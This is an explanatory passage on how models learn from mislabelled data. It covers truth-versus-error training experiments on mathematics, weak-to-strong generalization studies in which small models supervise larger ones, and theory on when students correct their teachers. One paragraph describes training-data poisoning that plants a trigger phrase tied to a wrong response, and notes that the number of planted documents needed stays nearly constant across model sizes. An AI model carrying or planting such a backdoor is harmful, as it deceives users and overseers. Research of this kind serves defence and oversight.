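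The clerk is powerful because they can concentrate all the corruption on violin carriers. Diochnos describes a weaker adversary who can interfere only with randomly selected examples, choosing whether to flip each one's label. This adversary can't raise the error rate for any kind of traveller above $\eta$. Even though the adversary is malicious, learning is therefore statistically no harder than under random noise, and any rate below one half is tolerable.

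Ordinary mistakes can be more concentrated than the clerk's forgeries. The clerk produced a tie between right and wrong labels, but Ben mislabels every double negative. To see what a student could learn from his labels, we can compare two hypothetical worlds in which he gives the same 1,000 answers. In one, two negatives cancel, and 200 of his answers are wrong. In the other, two negatives only reinforce each other, as they do in some dialects of English, and all his answers are right.

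Training the same network on the same questions and labels produces the same student in both worlds, so that student must be wrong about double negatives in one of them. Asking Ben for more labels doesn't help, since they would also be the same in both worlds.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the point exact. Call the worlds $A$ and $B$ and the labels $L$. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid L)}{P(B \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid A)}{P(L \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

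Ben would give these labels in either world, so the first fraction on the right equals 1 and seeing the labels doesn't change the odds.

The argument applies only to the labels. A student may also have other information, such as text by people who use double negatives correctly, or a few answers from someone more reliable than Ben. Its design may make some rules easier to learn than others. If networks had a built-in tendency to learn true rules, they could avoid learning a consistent mistake even when nothing in the labels showed it was wrong.

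### When truth and error are equally common

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) looked for such a lean by training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on contradictory mathematics. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice with worked steps, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. The models started from scratch, so they had no other source of mathematical knowledge.

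The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the corpus and followed one false rule for each type of problem in another. For example, $3(2x+5)-4x$ simplifies to $2x+15$. A random slip in the subtraction might give $2x+11$. A false rule that multiplies only the first term in a bracket gives $2x+5$, and it produces the same kind of mistake on every problem of that type.

The idea behind the experiment came from data compression. A model can store the correct method once and apply it everywhere, but it has to store each random error separately. A single false rule takes about as much room as the correct method. If training favours whatever takes less room, it should favour the correct method over random errors but not over a single false rule.

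Researchers usually test for such a preference with pair accuracy, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to a wrong one. But this measure is biased towards the correct answer whenever errors can take several forms. Suppose there are ten possible wrong answers, and the model hasn't memorised which of them appeared in training. If it reproduces the frequencies in its training data, it gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. Its pair accuracy is then 100%, even though it puts half its probability on wrong answers.

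Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

Every problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the errors can take. The table shows results averaged over four training runs. Its last two columns show how many of 500 new problems the models solved when they wrote out their most probable answer step by step.

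| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule | Solved after random errors | Solved after one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

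The largest model preferred correct solutions to random errors, but only by nine points above chance. Its pair accuracy was 37 points above chance, about four times as much. A second corpus, made with a different generator, gave almost the same preference for correct solutions, at 59.4%.

The smaller models' low shares don't mean they preferred errors, because a small model spreads some of its probability over wrong answers it has never seen, and the sum in the formula counts all of them. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, the 86-million-parameter model had a share of 99.7%, but the 3.5-million-parameter model had only 64.1%. This effect could therefore have hidden a slight preference for the truth in the small models. On the second corpus, such a preference was already visible at 12 million parameters.

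Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over a single false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the largest model's share was 49.3%.

When the false rule was more common than the truth, the smallest model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors had much less effect. In one test with four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution a share of 36%, well above the 20% that frequency alone would predict.

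At 86 million parameters, the model trained on random errors solved 17 percentage points more of the new problems than the model trained on a false rule. On factoring, the first solved 70% and the second 38%. This gap can arise without any preference for the truth, because random errors spread the wrong half of the probability over many answers, while a single false rule puts it all on one.

Krestnikov found the same thing in ordinary prose. In a corpus of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half of the text had its names swapped according to a fixed list, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models preferred the true paragraph to the altered one in only 46–49% of pairs. Each paragraph had only one altered version, so pair accuracy is a fair measure here and 50% is chance.

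### Errors that a model can predict from the problem

Unlike random errors, a false rule is predictable and allows only one wrong answer per problem. To separate these two differences, Krestnikov ran another experiment in which every problem had about 17 possible wrong answers and only the way of choosing among them changed. Krestnikov tested models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters on problems they had not seen in training.

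In the predictable version, the wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which of the ten to add, so a model could learn to work out the wrong answer. Other versions used the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or a calculation on all the numbers in the problem, which none of the models learned.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
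|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of three digits | 47.6–48.8% |
| By the sum of two digits | 48.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one false rule for all problems | 49.3–50.7% |

The correct answer scored above 50% when the model could not predict the error, and lower when one digit was enough to predict it. Models trained only on correct solutions scored above 96%, so the measure worked well at these sizes.

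However, the full change from about 55% to about 44% overstates the effect of predictability, because the wrong answers in the top two rows of the table came from the whole range of possibilities, while the versions based on one, two or three digits used only the ten table entries. Those three versions differ only in how hard the choice is to learn, and the share changed by three to six points among them.

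A share below 50% is also ambiguous. The model may have shifted towards the false system, or it may just have been less sure of the correct answer, which would also lower the share. Krestnikov had kept only ratios of probabilities and deleted the trained models, so the data can't distinguish the two explanations. The random and one-digit versions also used different problems, and one set may have been harder to learn from.

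A rough calculation suggests that the models only partly learned the one-digit pattern. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still nearly twice as probable as the wrong answer that the digit selected. Combining the two averages gives the correct answer about 43% of the probability, the selected wrong answer about 24% and all the other wrong answers about 33%. A model that had fully learned the pattern would give those other answers almost no probability.

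Krestnikov withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the work. One was that models favour the truth at every size, which did not hold once the new measure replaced pair accuracy. Another was that models actively prefer a coherent false rule to the truth. That apparent preference turned out to be an effect of the shorter solutions.

The third claim was that the preference for truth grows as the false system becomes more complicated. The evidence for it had come from corpora that used several false rules at random. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at 48%. A further test varied how many numbers a false rule had to store, from 1 to 64, and the share did not rise at 86 million parameters. The compression idea predicted the main contrast correctly but failed when tested directly, and Krestnikov now treats it only as motivation.

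One false rule doesn't fit the pattern. It added the same number to the first product in every calculation, so it was as consistent and predictable as any rule in the study. Yet the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This advantage is about as large as the one over random errors in the bigger models, so consistency can't be the whole explanation. The rule left the rest of each solution correct, which may matter, but Krestnikov had no measurements to explain the result.

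All of these models are small by current standards, and nearly all of the evidence comes from one researcher's artificial mathematics problems. The results with a single false rule are the best supported, because they held across several corpora, two network designs and model sizes from 3.5 million to 3 billion parameters.

### Mistakes with consequences and mistakes in a corner

The effect of a mistake also seems to depend on how far it spreads through a solution. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites Havrilla and Iyer (2024), who separated local mistakes, such as one miscalculation, from logical errors that make every later step wrong. Language models tolerated many local mistakes but were very sensitive to even a few logical errors. The exceptional rule in Krestnikov's study was local in this sense.

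A network may be less likely to learn a consistent mistake if the mistake conflicts with something else in the data. Krestnikov added steps that checked the problems' results against other areas of mathematics, where the false rule would cause conflicts. Pair accuracy against the false rule then rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest model and from 51% to 61% in the largest. Krestnikov did not compute the share for this test, so part of the rise may come from the flaw in pair accuracy. But the result fits the argument about the two worlds, because the checks gave the models evidence that the contradictory solutions alone did not contain.

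Some errors affect such a small part of the data that nothing else there contradicts them. Suppose someone plants a few documents in an enormous training set, each pairing the same rare phrase with the same wrong response. The overall error rate barely changes, but almost every example that contains the phrase is now wrong. If only the share of bad examples mattered, a larger training set would dilute the attack. Krestnikov cites a study by Souly and colleagues (2025), which found that the number of planted documents needed for the attack to work stays nearly constant for language models of different sizes.

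## Do strong students copy the mistakes of a weaker model that teaches them?

A small language model makes many of its mistakes because it lacks the knowledge or ability to do better. These mistakes depend on the question, so they aren't random, but they don't follow a single false rule either. This makes it hard to guess whether a larger model taught by the small one would learn them. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023. They wanted to know what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Nobody could run that experiment directly, so they used a small model in place of the people.

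They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on ground truth and had it label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels with no correction for errors, which they call naive fine-tuning. To measure the strong ceiling, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on ground truth. Performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between its supervisor and that ceiling:

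$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 60%, for a PGR of 0. But a PGR of 0 doesn't prove copying, because a student that corrected some errors and made as many new ones would get the same score.

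### Naive training in 2023

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

Burns and colleagues tested models on three kinds of task. They turned 22 public language datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. In chess puzzles, the model had to find the best first move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of several chatbot responses a person would prefer, using ChatGPT training data. Developers use such predictions as the reward when they train assistants, so this task is the closest of the three to real supervision.

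The student outperformed its supervisor in almost every setting. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. When the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, the median was about 25%.

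Results were weaker on the other tasks. In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. With a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues left open why results were so much better on the language tasks than in reward modelling.

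Far more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments still matter because Burns and colleagues took measurements to find out why the students recovered only part of the gap.

### Signs of copying

One of those measurements is student-supervisor agreement, the fraction of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer. After naive fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, for all three kinds of task and every size of model. Ada's ideal student agreed with her on 80% of questions because she was right on 80%. A student that agrees with an 80%-accurate supervisor on 90% of questions must repeat at least half of the supervisor's mistakes.

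For two-way questions, the exact number follows from the agreement $a$, the supervisor's accuracy $w$ and the student's accuracy $s$. The share of all questions that both get wrong is

$$\frac{1 + a - w - s}{2}.$$

If the supervisor is 80% accurate, the student is 85% accurate, and they agree on 90% of examples, then the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes on 12.5% of examples. It corrects them on another 7.5% and makes new mistakes on 2.5%.

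A student can make the same mistake as its teacher without copying it, though. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student might have got them wrong even if it had been trained on ground truth.

The changes in accuracy during training are better evidence. The student's accuracy typically rose throughout when supervisor and student were close in ability, but when the gap was large, it often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). The student had seen each example at most once by then, so it must have been learning something general about the kinds of question its supervisor got wrong, rather than memorising individual labels as Zhang and colleagues' networks did.

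Burns and colleagues estimated how much copying the supervisor's errors hurts the student by finding the point in training when the student was most accurate against the ground-truth labels. Stopping there would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, compared with training to the end. This method isn't usable in practice, because it requires the labels that the supervisor is supposed to replace. Stopping according to the supervisor's own labels gained only about 5 of the 15 points on the language tasks. The estimates may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements is often high partly by chance, but they leave out any errors that the student learned from the start.

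A student with a PGR of 25–50% has 50–75 points left to recover. Even if the 15 points are taken at face value, late overfitting to the supervisor explains only part of that shortfall.

Burns and colleagues found that simple classifiers reading the student's activations were noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. They trained these classifiers, called linear probes, on a subset of the language tasks. A probe trained with ground truth was 72% accurate on the original strong model and 78% accurate after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on ground truth reached 82%. Training on weak labels had thus made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations. As with Liu and Lu's arithmetic network, though, finding those answers required some knowledge of the truth.

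### Larger students repeated fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they were trained to match the supervisor, without early stopping. One might expect the opposite, because a larger network can represent more complicated patterns and so could imitate its supervisor more closely. The trend was strongest on the questions that the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared in the loss, not only in the final answers.

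"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with fairly little fine-tuning data. Similarly, earlier work on distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, found that students often matched their teachers' predictions surprisingly badly, even when they had enough capacity to match them well.

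Larger students may copy fewer errors because they are bad at imitating small models, or because they know more of the answers. The agreement figures can't separate these explanations. A two-way question has only one wrong answer, so a student that disagrees with a wrong label is necessarily right, and copying fewer errors is the same result as answering more of the mislabeled questions correctly. The difference matters a great deal for a future student that both knows more and imitates better.

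EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the student's situation using Bayes' rule. The labels are evidence for imitating the supervisor, because they fit its rules of thumb better than they fit the truth. But the pretrained student starts with a prior that favours correct answers.

The evidence accumulates quickly, however. Suppose that one hypothesis predicts every label of an 80% accurate supervisor, while another predicts the truth plus 20% random errors. On average, each label multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 1.65, so 100 labels multiply them by more than $10^{21}$. If only prior beliefs kept the student from copying the supervisor's errors, they would have to be extraordinarily strong to outweigh thousands of labels. Ordinary fine-tuning probably also has trouble finding an accurate description of a small model's errors.

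Either way, a student given enough labels should eventually copy its teacher. Burns and colleagues expected unlimited data to result in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a test in which language models learned from a smaller teacher's outputs on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The larger students outperformed their teacher only when data was limited. With enough tokens, their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. The paper's explanation is that a larger student can represent whatever function the teacher computes, and will settle on that function after seeing the teacher's outputs on enough different inputs.

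This result is a reason for caution about the trend with size, although predicting text from a teacher's outputs differs from answering two-way questions after a short fine-tuning run. Burns and colleagues' larger students may have copied less because they had too little data to learn how, in which case more labels would have made them worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise recommends against training a strong model for too long on weak labels.

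### The same number of mistakes in different places

To find out how much the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues replaced the small model's mistakes with artificial ones. They began with a case in which the student could imitate its supervisor exactly. They represented each question in SciQ, a set of science questions, as a list of numbers taken from a mid-sized model's activations. Each supervisor was a linear probe that could use only the first $k$ numbers. The student was a linear probe that could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor by giving the remaining numbers no weight. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions and used them to label another 13,000.

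The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right. They did not agree on every question, because the data were finite and the training mildly penalized large weights.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, flipping enough at random to match the supervisors' error rates. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

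In a third version, the researchers combined both kinds of error by taking a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers and flipping various shares of its labels at random. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's before the flips. The student had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as Sudjianto and Burakov's formula for linear regression would predict.

These students were new linear classifiers, and nothing in their training favoured correct answers over the supervisor's answers. A pretrained language model might resist better. Burns and colleagues therefore returned to fine-tuning whole models and made six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same accuracy. The errors fell on:

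- the questions that the weak supervisor really got wrong
- randomly chosen questions
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the questions that the strong ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence

The PGR varied widely among the six sets, and the course of training differed too. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout, but with the weak supervisor's real errors, they often improved for a while and then began to learn the errors. Students began to learn the errors much sooner when the errors fell on the longest questions.

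Length is among the easiest features to recognise. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, this scheme mislabels all of the longest 30% of questions, so a student that can tell long questions from short ones is in the same position as Ben's student with double negatives. A real small model's errors seem to lie between these length-based errors and random noise, since students did learn them but took longer.

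In the last test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by ending every prompt with the supervisor's answer, in words like "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could copy that answer instead of having to predict it. Under naive training, average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. Even with the confidence loss, an extra training term that encourages a student to keep its own confident answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

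In this test, the students knew as much as before, and the labels had the same errors in the same places. The only change was that the labels were easier to imitate, and that wiped out nearly the whole gain. Knowing the correct answer evidently doesn't protect a strong model from learning the wrong one if the wrong one is easier to produce. The test is extreme because real supervisors don't write their verdicts into the question, but a model that can predict its supervisor's verdicts might learn to copy them anyway.

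### Small models are imperfect stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues name two main ways in which their experiments may have been too easy, and the first concerns a student's ability to imitate its supervisor's errors. GPT-4 had read an enormous amount of human writing but very little, if anything, about how a particular small model misclassifies science questions. If future models predict people as well as Burns and colleagues expect, they may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of small models. The decline in copying as students get larger could then be specific to this set-up, and might even reverse.

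Chong and colleagues' model learned crowd workers' mistakes, which is some evidence that students pick up human errors readily. But this evidence comes from a single student model, and there was no equally accurate small model to compare with the crowd workers as a supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether today's strongest models behave similarly when the labels come from people who know much less, such as nine-year-old schoolchildren.

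They also worry that the students had probably already seen good answers. Web pages contain many science questions like those in SciQ, along with correct answers written by people, so the pretraining data included examples of human-level performance on many of the tasks. If a future model knows things that no person has written down, that knowledge may be harder to bring out with weak labels.

They tested this second concern with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were linear probes on two DINO models, which had learned from unlabeled images. The results on ImageNet were as follows.

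| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Probe on DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Leaked answers therefore can't fully explain weak-to-strong generalization. Still, the DINO models had learned about ordinary objects that people can easily name, which is very different from knowledge that humans can't reach. The test also doesn't address the first concern, because DINO's training hadn't prepared it to imitate AlexNet's mistakes.

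### Later tests with newer models

Other groups have since reproduced the basic finding with models that anyone can download. EleutherAI used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Most of these runs included the confidence loss, but at this scale it made little difference compared with ordinary training.

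EleutherAI also twice relabelled the training data with the student's own answers and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on them. The second student didn't consistently do better than the first, even though its labels contained fewer errors, which suggests that copying the weak supervisor's errors wasn't the main obstacle. The remaining errors may have been ones that a model of this kind would make anyway.

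Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) made the clearest later measurement of copying, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters with three students of 7–9 billion and trained each pair on 15 of the original language tasks, for a total of 180 runs. On average, the supervisors were 79.2% accurate, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, so the PGR calculated from these averages is about 46%.

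They then looked only at test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. This excludes questions that were too hard for both, since the strong model could learn to answer the ones that remained. The students answered 71.9% of these questions correctly and so repeated the supervisor's mistake on about 28%. All the students were trained with the confidence loss, and naive students would probably have repeated more of the mistakes.

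Students also followed their supervisors to correct answers. On questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right, the students were right 42.2% of the time. A weak supervisor can have knowledge that the strong model lacks, so a student that ignored its supervisor whenever they disagreed would also lose some correct answers. For the same reason, the "ceiling" isn't a true upper limit. Goel and colleagues estimate that combining both sources of knowledge could give 89.2% accuracy, about three points above it.

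Results have been more uneven in mathematics, where students learn from whole written solutions. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained large models on answers from smaller ones in the same family, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set.

| Supervisor and student | PGR on GSM8K | PGR on MATH |
|---|---|---|
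| Llama 3, 8 billion to 70 billion parameters | 7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion to 67 billion parameters | 51% | 66% |

The 7% looks worse than it is. The reported scores imply that the supervisor was about 74.8% accurate on GSM8K and the ceiling about 80.4%. Because that gap is under six points, a small change in accuracy moves the PGR a lot. A low PGR also doesn't show which mistakes the student repeated. Shi and colleagues attribute the low PGR to the supervisor's wrong answers, with good reason. When they trained the same Llama student only on answers that the supervisor gave consistently over repeated attempts, its PGR rose to 99%.

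Judging chatbot responses has remained difficult. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat preferences and on checking mathematics and code. Most of the standard methods recovered around 20% of the gap. On chat preferences, two researchers spent a week tuning four of these methods and reached 23%, close to the poor results on reward modelling in 2023. AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 97%, so the labels did not limit recovery to the lower figure. But one of the agents' best ideas gave no clear improvement when the team tried it on a production-scale model.

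Some supervisors make errors that follow a feature irrelevant to the task. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may rely on the background and then mislabel a cow on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors with this kind of bias on several image benchmarks, using ten pairs of models. The student's advantage over its supervisor tended to shrink as the proportion of unusual examples, such as cows on sand, in the student's training set moved away from the proportion in the supervisor's. According to their theory, the advantage can vanish even with unlimited labels. A student may therefore correct its supervisor on one set of images but fail to do so on another.

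### Has the trend with size held up?

No published study seems to have repeated the size comparison with newer models. Goel and colleagues' students were all about the same size, and the other studies mostly report how much of the gap a student closed, not how often students of different sizes repeated the same supervisor's errors. The finding that larger students copy less therefore rests mainly on one family of models from 2023, fine-tuned on limited data.

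The indirect evidence is mixed. Students keep outperforming their supervisors across new model families, and the students in Goel and colleagues' experiment corrected most of the mistakes they could, which is reassuring. But in the large distillation runs the student only matched its teacher, and putting the verdict in the prompt eliminated the gain for models that had otherwise done well. It would be unwise to assume that a bigger student will correct its supervisor's errors.

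The supervisor's ability may matter as well as the student's. Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they agree than their accuracies alone would produce. Two models that are each 80% accurate on two-choice questions would agree on 68% of them if their errors were independent, since both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5.

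Students gained less from supervisors that were more similar to them before training. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in their accuracy. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found a related pattern across 52 language models, in which comparing the internal representations of student and supervisor predicted how well the student would do. Both results are correlations, and nobody knows how to make two models less similar without also changing their abilities.

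Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A student that already shares its supervisor's mistakes has no basis for correcting them. But they compared models of roughly equal accuracy, so the finding applies more directly to a strong model taught by a near equal than to GPT-4 taught by a GPT-2-level model.

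## Which part of a teacher's error reaches the student?

In Goel and colleagues' experiment, students gained less from supervisors that resembled them. Simple mathematical models predict this and give a formula for how much of a teacher's error the student picks up. The formula is easiest to derive when the answers are numbers rather than classes and the loss is the squared difference between an answer and the label.

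### Errors that the student can represent

Suppose the correct answer is $f = 3x_1$ and the teacher answers $4x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated measured quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher's error is $x_1 + 2x_2$, so its mean squared error is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. The squares add, as in Pythagoras' theorem, because uncorrelated quantities behave like perpendicular directions.

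A student that gets unlimited answers from this teacher but can use only $x_1$ has to answer $ax_1$ for some number $a$, and $a = 4$ fits the teacher's answers best. The student inherits the teacher's error in $x_1$ but cannot express the error in $x_2$, so its mean squared error is 1. A student that can use only $x_2$ learns $2x_2$. It inherits the teacher's error in $x_2$, which adds 4 to its mean squared error, and misses $3x_1$ entirely, which adds another 9, for a total of 13.

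The same reasoning works for any number of directions. With enough data, a linear student learns whichever function within its reach is closest to the teacher's answers. Mathematicians call this operation a projection. Write $P$ for the projection onto what the student can represent and $Q$ for whatever is left over. If the teacher answers $f + e$, the student learns $Pf + Pe$, which differs from the truth by $Pe - Qf$. These two parts are perpendicular, so

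$$\text{student error} = \|Qf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the mean squared size. The first term is a floor, the error that the student would have even after training on ground truth. The second is the inherited part of the teacher's error. The teacher's own error is $\|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$, so the student beats the teacher exactly when the part it discards, $\|Qe\|^2$, is larger than its floor.

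The formula explains the two imaginary worlds of Li and Cai, where supervisors with the same average error of 5 produced students with errors of 3 and 6. In both worlds, the floor is 2 and the supervisors' error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. A student that can represent only the small part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that can represent only the large part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisors' average. In both worlds, training on ground truth would have produced a better student.

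Picking the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake. Suppose a student can use only $x_1$ and has a choice of two teachers, one with error $x_1$ and the other with error $0.1x_1 + 3x_2$. The second teacher's squared error is about nine times as large, but its student ends up with a squared error of 0.01 instead of 1. Li and Cai prove that combining supervisors according to their own errors can make the student's excess error over its floor arbitrarily many times larger than necessary. In their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when they did. They leave open how often real supervisors behave like the simulated ones.

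### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

In the example above, the student that uses $x_1$ answers $4x_1$ and its teacher answers $4x_1 + 2x_2$. Their mean squared disagreement is 4, and the student's error is also 4 lower than the teacher's. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this disagreement the misfit and prove that, under certain conditions,

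$$\text{student error} \le \text{teacher error} - \text{misfit}.$$

The student must be able to represent the truth, and it must find the best possible fit to the teacher's answers. The set of functions it can represent must also be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex, for example, if training changes only the last linear layer of a network.

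The proof treats the teacher, the student and the truth as the corners of a triangle. The student is the closest point to the teacher within its set, so a small step from the student towards the truth, which stays inside the set, cannot bring it closer to the teacher. The angle at the student's corner is therefore at least 90 degrees. This means the squared length of the opposite side, from the teacher to the truth, is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the other two sides.

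The result is surprising because, if the conditions hold, anyone can find out how much a student has improved on its teacher without ground truth, just by measuring the misfit between their answers. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

They also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth and have limited data. This version adds a term proportional to the square root of the floor, so even a small floor can matter. It also adds terms that shrink with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes 16 times as much data.

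An example from Li and Cai shows that when the student can't represent the truth, the misfit can be the same whether the student does better or worse than its teacher. They describe two worlds with the same teacher, the same student and a misfit of 1. In one world, the teacher's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, a gain of 3. In the other, the teacher's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, a loss of 1. The two worlds differ only in the truth, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them, though some clean labels would.

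*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other loss functions, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The functions a real classifier can represent often don't form a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju also prove a version for weighted averages of several strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

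None of this applies to accuracy, because a student that disagrees with its teacher on a question with two possible answers may be either correcting a mistake or making a new one. The gain in accuracy therefore cannot exceed the rate of disagreement, and it is usually smaller. A badly trained student also disagrees with its teacher, so a large misfit is a good sign only if the student has fitted the labels as well as it can.

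### Mistakes that are expensive to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses neighbouring inputs, such as different wordings of the same sentence, to explain how a student corrects its teacher's errors in classification. The teacher can be very crude. In one example, it labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all other reviews unlabelled.

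Suppose one review says it is incredible how dull a film is, and another says it is horrible how dull the film is. The teacher wrongly labels the first positive and correctly labels the second negative. A student that only counts words can reproduce both labels, including the mistake, by giving "incredible" a positive weight and "horrible" a negative one. But a student that represents sentences by their meaning will place the two reviews close together and can't easily give them opposite labels, so copying the mistake on the first would mean contradicting the correct label on the second.

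Two conditions make this precise. One is that the student is robust, meaning it usually gives neighbouring inputs the same label. It doesn't have to do so for every input. If an input and a random neighbour get different labels 1% of the time on average, then for at least 90% of inputs, at most 10% of neighbours get a different label.

The other condition, called expansion, is that mislabelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. For any sufficiently large set $U$ of mislabelled inputs, the neighbours $N(U)$ must satisfy

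$$P(N(U) \mid \text{correctly labelled}) > c\,P(U \mid \text{mislabelled})$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose the teacher is right on 80% of inputs and $c$ is 1.5. A tenth of the mislabelled inputs make up 2% of all inputs, and their correctly labelled neighbours make up more than 12%. A student that treats neighbours alike can match the wrong labels on the 2% only by contradicting right ones on a much larger group. Training to fit the teacher's labels then pushes the student towards the truth.

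Lang and colleagues prove that researchers can, in principle, check the expansion condition on a finite sample. They also find evidence that it holds on real data, although they describe their experiments as limited in scope. Their theory also covers inputs that the teacher doesn't label, since a robust student can carry over the right answer from labelled neighbours.

Ben's double negatives show that the theory depends on how the student represents sentences. If the student represents "it is not untrue that Paris is in France" as close to "Paris is in France", Ben's mistake is hard to copy, because he labels the plain sentence correctly. The mistake is easy to copy if the student keeps double negatives in a separate region, as Ben's stronger student did, because nearly all the neighbouring sentences are mislabelled too.

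### A student that could copy everything

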